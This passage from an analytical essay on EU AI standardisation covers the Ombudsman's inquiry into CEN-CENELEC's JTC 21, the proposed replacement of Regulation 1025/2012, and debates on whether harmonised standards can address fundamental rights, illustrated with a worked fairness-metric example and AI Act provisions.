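The Commission argued that *Public.Resource.Org* covers only standards it has cited, that drafts and minutes have no legal effect, and that disclosing them would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was not fully satisfied. In her letter of 30 April, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), she pointed out that the Court had taken no position on documents from the drafting process, so the public interest in seeing them might still outweigh secrecy.

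The Commission also rejected the comparison with its expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Under such a rule, companies that provide AI systems could not take part in JTC 21. That is a good reason not to copy the rule, but it doesn't justify keeping experts' employers secret, since a company's engineer can name the company and still take part. The Commission's only response on publishing the committee's composition was that somebody would have to assess the effect on CEN-CENELEC's business model.

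Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. She also noted its efforts to bring in more civil society groups. But she encouraged it to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more open, and made a series of non-binding suggestions. Her finding concerns the Commission's conduct, not whether JTC 21 is balanced.

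### The proposal to replace Regulation 1025/2012

On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a regulation to replace Regulation 1025/2012, the law under which it requests and cites standards. The Commission wants to cut the average time for writing a standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The new regulation would set clearer deadlines for requested standards and clarify when the Commission may use common specifications. Companies could use interim results from the standards bodies to support their claims of conformity. Other standards organisations could contribute, and outside technical specifications would have a larger role.

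M/593 gave CEN and CENELEC less than two years to cover ten subjects in a field with few settled methods. They approved EN 18286 just over three years after the first request, which was longer than M/593 allowed but well under the six-year average. Clearer deadlines may help the Commission hold the standards bodies to a timetable, but the bodies will still miss it if it is unrealistic.

OpenForum Europe, which promotes openness in information technology, welcomed the proposal (Adach, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, 2026). The Commission says the changes will widen participation for smaller firms, but SMEUnited, which represents small businesses, objects that the changes risk reducing these firms' role in standard-setting to supporting EU legislation (EUbusiness, *New Standardisation Regulation*, 2026).

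The announced changes could ease the legitimacy problem or make it worse. Involving more standards organisations would reduce dependence on CEN and CENELEC, but consumer groups would have to follow more committees on the same budgets. Companies would get interim results sooner, perhaps before the public had finished commenting on them. Faster drafting would not in itself make it clearer whom an expert works for. The Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the proposal before it can become law, and until then Regulation 1025/2012 continues to apply to the AI standards.

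## Can a technical standard show respect for fundamental rights?

Gornet and Maxwell's main objection is that no committee can write a standard that certifies respect for fundamental rights, because deciding whether a system violates a right is a job for legislators and judges. This objection would hold even if JTC 21 were perfectly balanced and met every deadline. The rights are those in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, such as privacy, a fair trial and freedom from discrimination. Most of the debate is about discrimination, which engineers have many ways to measure.

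### Gornet and Maxwell's argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A standard that companies use to prove compliance must state what is acceptable.
2. Whether a system violates a right depends on the context and on a weighing of interests that belongs to legislators and courts.
3. Choosing a fairness measure, or a threshold for one, settles part of that weighing. It is a value judgement even when it looks technical.
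4. Therefore, standards should not decide which risks are acceptable, which fairness measure is right for a given use, or how much accuracy to give up for fairness.

Standards can still set a common vocabulary, explain how to calculate each known fairness measure, describe how to run a risk management system, and require companies to disclose their scores.

Deciding whether a rule respects fundamental rights can require weighing its purpose against its effects, as a 2017 case at the Court of Justice shows. Greece required all police recruits to be at least 1.70 metres tall, which excluded far more women than men. The Court then considered whether the requirement was justified. It accepted that a police force needs fit officers, but doubted that height was a good test of fitness and thought that Greece could test candidates' fitness directly. It left the final decision to the Greek courts.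 By contrast, a tester checking a toy's wheel only has to see whether it fits inside the small-parts cylinder, and need not consider what the wheel is for.

### One tool and two groups

Suppose a prison service uses a tool to predict who will commit another crime after release. The tool assesses 1,000 people in each of two groups. In the first group, 500 people reoffend, and in the second, 200 do. In both groups, the tool flags 70 percent of those who reoffend, and 70 percent of the people it flags do reoffend.

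| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders the tool flags (70%) | 350 | 140 |
| All people the tool flags (350 ÷ 0.7 and 140 ÷ 0.7) | 500 | 200 |
| People the tool flags wrongly | 150 | 60 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Share of non-reoffenders the tool flags | 30% | 7.5% |

The tool passes two common tests of fairness. It flags the same share of the people who will reoffend in each group (equal recall, or equal opportunity), and its flags are right equally often in each group (equal precision, or predictive parity). But it fails a test that compares false positive rates, because someone who will not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second.

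The provider cannot remove the conflict by adjusting the tool. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that the rates are tied together:

false positive rate = (cases ÷ non-cases) × ((1 − precision) ÷ precision) × recall

The false positive rate for the first group is 1 × (0.3 ÷ 0.7) × 0.7, or 30 percent. In the second group, the ratio of cases to non-cases is 0.25 instead of 1, so the rate is 7.5 percent. When two groups have different shares of true cases, an imperfect tool with the same precision and recall for both must have different false positive rates.

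Another tool might also find 70 percent of reoffenders but wrongly flag 15 percent of non-reoffenders in both groups. That would mean 75 false flags in the first group and 120 in the second. Its flags would be right 82 percent of the time in the first group but only 54 percent in the second.

A standard that required equal precision and recall would approve the first tool, even though it wrongly flags some groups more often than others. Requiring equal false positive rates instead would rule that tool out, but would allow flags to be less reliable for some groups than for others. Which standard is better depends partly on what happens to the people flagged. False positives matter a great deal if those people stay in prison longer, but if they get help finding a flat, missing someone may be worse.

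Gornet and Maxwell give the example of COMPAS, an American tool that predicts reoffending. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that it wrongly labelled black defendants high-risk far more often than white ones. Its maker used a different measure of fairness and replied that the scores were equally reliable for both groups.

Using an average is also a choice, and it can hide high error rates in one group. If a face-recognition system makes errors for 4 percent of people in each of five equal-sized groups, its average error rate is 4 percent. A system that makes errors for 1 percent of people in four of the groups and 16 percent in the fifth has the same average. Comparing the best-served group with the worst-served would reveal the difference, but Gornet and Maxwell point out that such measures are unstable. If the error rate in the best-served group fell from 0.2 to 0.1 percent, the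 ratio between worst and best would double even if the worst-served group's error rate stayed the same.

### Value judgements in safety standards

Product-safety standards already contain value judgements, so the objection can't rest on those alone. Writing EN 71, the toy-safety standard, meant deciding how hard a tester should pull on a wheel. A harder pull would keep a few more dangerous toys off the market and make other toys more expensive. Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes how product-safety assessors rank hazards by likelihood and severity, then use a risk acceptability policy to decide which ones to tolerate. The harms they consider can include discrimination and breaches of privacy.

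Medical AI raises the same difficulty even when nobody mentions rights. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch et al., 2026) discusses an app said to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, with 99.8 percent accuracy. If two people in a thousand have melanoma, a program that labels everyone healthy is just as accurate. A useful detector must raise some false alarms, so its developer must decide how many unnecessary examinations are worth one cancer found. Giving each type of error a numerical weight already assumes that a patient's death can be traded against the efficiency of a health service.

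Gornet and Maxwell make a stronger case when they argue that the law reserves the weighing of rights for courts. *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, a 2025 paper on people's tendency to over-trust machines, also finds a "fundamental mismatch" between product-safety law and the protection of rights. It explains that protecting rights relies on assessing proportionality, that is, whether a measure's aim justifies its effect on a person's rights. A toy standard can reasonably aim to reduce injuries among children overall, but an applicant whom a tool rejects because of her ethnicity has a claim even if the tool treats everyone else well.

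A statistical gap between groups is not in itself discrimination, because there may be a lawful reason for it. Gornet and Maxwell therefore go too far when they compare a fairness threshold to a permitted level of discrimination. In 1978, American agencies adopted a rule of thumb for hiring. If one group's selection rate was below four-fifths of the highest group's rate, they would generally treat this as evidence of adverse impact, but it didn't settle whether the employer had broken the law. A European standard could likewise set a gap above which a provider must investigate. The risk, which Gornet and Maxwell also raise, is that companies with a gap just under the threshold would declare their systems "fair enough" and stop there.

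### Acceptable risk in the draft standards

The draft risk management standard, prEN 18228, covers risks to fundamental rights as well as health and safety, and according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) it explicitly takes the needs of vulnerable people into account. But the draft text, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (May 2026), "does not specify acceptable risk levels", although Gornet and Maxwell expected harmonised standards always to aim for thresholds because of their legal effect. Instead, the provider must set objective criteria for acceptable risk, estimate the probability and severity of each harm, reduce the risks, and compare the remaining risk with its own criteria.

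EN ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, also requires manufacturers to set their own criteria, and some of the AI draft's definitions come from it. A standard can therefore support a product law without stating what is acceptable, so the first premise is wrong as a general claim.

The drafters have therefore respected the limit that Gornet and Maxwell proposed, but the two probably would not welcome the result. They wanted regulators and judges to decide whether a system was fair enough, whereas the draft has the provider decide first. If the Commission cites the finished standard for all of Article 9, authorities will have to presume that a provider which followed the process has met the Act's requirement that the remaining risk be acceptable. Authorities could still challenge the provider's criteria, but the standard would give them no figure to compare those criteria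 with.

The European Commission asked for the standards to include "objectively verifiable criteria" where applicable. An auditor can verify that a company wrote down its own criteria and applied them, but would need another source to judge whether those criteria were good.

Annex C of the draft, which is only informative, may help. It deals with fundamental rights, including how their protection varies and how to set acceptability criteria for "interferences" with them. In law, an interference is a limitation of a right that may or may not be justified, so the drafters have at least recognised that the question needs more than an estimate of probability and severity. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) has agreed to contribute research and expertise to JTC 21. This should improve the guidance but cannot give the committee a court's authority.

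A standard can also lose useful material between drafts. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the enquiry draft of the quality management standard, suggests four ways to check how a provider handles risks to rights: consulting people the system may affect, testing it in real conditions, asking independent experts to review it, and consulting the bodies that enforce rights. They appear in a note to the definition of "verification", taken from an earlier version of prEN 18228. The May 2026 version of that definition no longer contains them, though JTC 21 may have moved them elsewhere.

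The draft on bias, prEN 18283, also gives companies considerable influence over what counts as a problem. StandICT.eu's *AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* reproduces the draft's scope, which includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification", but a company might not have thought to specify a particular bias as unwanted.

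### Can anyone set performance thresholds for AI?

For a narrow task, a committee could set a performance threshold for AI by choosing a set of test images, a measure and a minimum score. The American standards agency NIST already ranks face-recognition systems by their error rates, and turning a ranking into a pass mark is technically easy. Gornet and Maxwell's 2024 claim that such thresholds were nearly impossible to establish for AI, because its behaviour is probabilistic and depends so much on the situation and the training data, is therefore too strong. Article 9 of the AI Act also requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined in advance and that suit the system's purpose.

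Finding one threshold for every use is much harder, because a text that covers both a melanoma detector and a CV tool can hardly prescribe the same score for both. JTC 21 doesn't seem to be trying to find one. It first planned to cover accuracy and robustness together in prEN 18229-2, but StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists accuracy as a separate fourth part whose scope isn't specific to any sector. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* still has the old title for part 2, above a summary about transparency, so the division may not be final.

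The Commission asked for a standard under which providers select, declare and validate their own accuracy metrics and levels. It also asked, where justified, for measures for particular kinds of system, tested against "suitably defined levels". The standard could therefore set thresholds in some fields, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to concentrate on procedure. They note that JTC 21 is preparing technical reports on computer vision and language tasks, but doubt that even these will settle the value judgements.

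### Compliance with the AI Act is not compliance with the Charter

A strong reply to Gornet and Maxwell is that the presumption of conformity covers the requirements of the AI Act, not the Charter. A company that follows a cited standard on bias is presumed to have looked for bias as Article 10 requires, but its tool is not presumed to be free of discrimination. According to the Act's preamble, classifying a system as high-risk does not imply that using it is lawful under other EU legislation.

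In a discrimination case, the burden of proof may even shift to the employer. If a rejected applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, EU law requires the employer to prove that there was none. The employer could produce the CV tool's declaration of conformity, but the judge would not have to accept it as proof.

Legally, meeting a standard under the AI Act does not certify that a system respects fundamental rights. But Gornet and Maxwell expect buyers to misread the CE marking on AI systems, as many already do on ordinary products. A hospital or town council that sees the marking may assume an independent body has checked the system for discrimination, when perhaps only the provider has.

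*It's complicated* (2025) warns that if the Act required tests for discrimination only in a system's input data, standards might not require tests of its output, and following them could create a false sense of safety. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) nonetheless proposes fairness standards with a badge that companies could advertise as a sign of trustworthiness. The badge might reward careful firms, but it would also increase the risk of misunderstanding.

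### Disclosure and narrower standards

If a standard does not specify a fairness measure, each provider will choose its own. The maker of the prison tool could advertise the tool's equal precision without mentioning the false accusations. Gornet and Maxwell accept that companies are likely to pick the measure that makes them look best, and that including it in a standard would lend it legitimacy. A list of fairness measures is not enough if providers can choose freely from it.

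*Three pathways for standardisation and ethical disclosure by default* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2023) considers three ways for standards bodies to handle hard questions about values. They could answer the questions themselves, but they lack the democratic legitimacy to do so. They could write down whatever consensus they find, but this would leave many conflicts for developers and users to settle later. The paper favours a third way, "ethical disclosure by default", in which standards would set minimum requirements for testing, documentation and public reporting, and people with local knowledge and legitimate authority would answer the questions about values.

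For the prison tool, such a standard could require the provider to publish recall, precision and false positive rates for each group. The provider could no longer hide the figures of 30 and 7.5 percent, and the prison service could decide whether the tool suited its purpose. The Act already requires a provider's technical documentation to justify its choice of metrics and report accuracy for relevant groups, but that documentation is mainly for authorities. Laux and colleagues would make more of the information public.

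Disclosure works only if the people who read the figures understand them and have a reason to act. A prison service under pressure to prevent crime may see the figures on false accusations and buy the tool anyway. The people the tool flags have the best reason to object, but the proposal gives them little power unless "local stakeholders" includes them.

Gornet is more open to detailed standards in her doctoral thesis, *From trustworthy AI to technical standards* (2025), than in her paper with Maxwell. She finds that standards bodies avoid difficult value judgements by staying general, and so repeat the ethics charters they were supposed to make practical. She recommends standards for particular uses, with requirements specific to the technology and its context. A standard only for CV tools could specify which groups to compare and which errors to report. The standards body would still have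 to weigh the interests of rejected applicants against those of employers. Narrower standards therefore address the problem of context better than the question of whether standards bodies have the authority to make such judgements.

*Achieving Socio-Economic Parity through the Lens of EU AI Act* (2025) instead proposes selecting fairness metrics for a particular context and setting acceptable thresholds as part of an impact assessment. This is sensible where somebody has to carry out an assessment, which is less often than Gornet and Maxwell suggest.

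### Protection outside the standards

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. The requirement applies to public bodies and to private organisations that provide public services, except when they use AI for critical infrastructure. It also applies to any deployer that uses AI to score people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A private company that ranks job applicants with a CV tool is normally exempt. The final text is therefore narrower than Gornet and Maxwell's description, which treats the assessment as mandatory for the high-risk systems listed in Annex III.

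The prison service would have to do the assessment, describing how it planned to use the tool, whom the tool was likely to affect and how it might harm them, who would oversee it, and what would happen if things went wrong, including how people could complain. It would then notify the market surveillance authority of the results. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) sets out elements for a model template. Even with a good template, the deployer would have to make the hardest decision, which is how much harm is too much, because Article 27 doesn't specify this.

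Article 77 lets the public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality bodies and data protection authorities, obtain the documentation that the Act requires when they need it for their work. If the documentation isn't enough to show whether somebody has broken rights law, they can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test. An equality body could use these powers to find the difference in false accusations that no single prisoner could see.

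Under Article 82, a market surveillance authority must act against a high-risk system that endangers fundamental rights, even if the system complies with the Act. The legislators evidently did not think compliance guaranteed respect for rights.

Courts ultimately decide whether a system respects fundamental rights, but usually only after it has been in use. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer relies on most kinds of system listed in Annex III to make a decision that significantly affects them. The explanation may help them bring a case if they know about the system and can afford a lawyer.

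In 2020 a court in The Hague stopped the Dutch government from using SyRI, a system that combined personal data to identify possible welfare fraud. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but held that the law behind SyRI did not fairly balance that aim against people's right to private life. One reason was that the government had not disclosed enough about how the system worked for anyone to check it.
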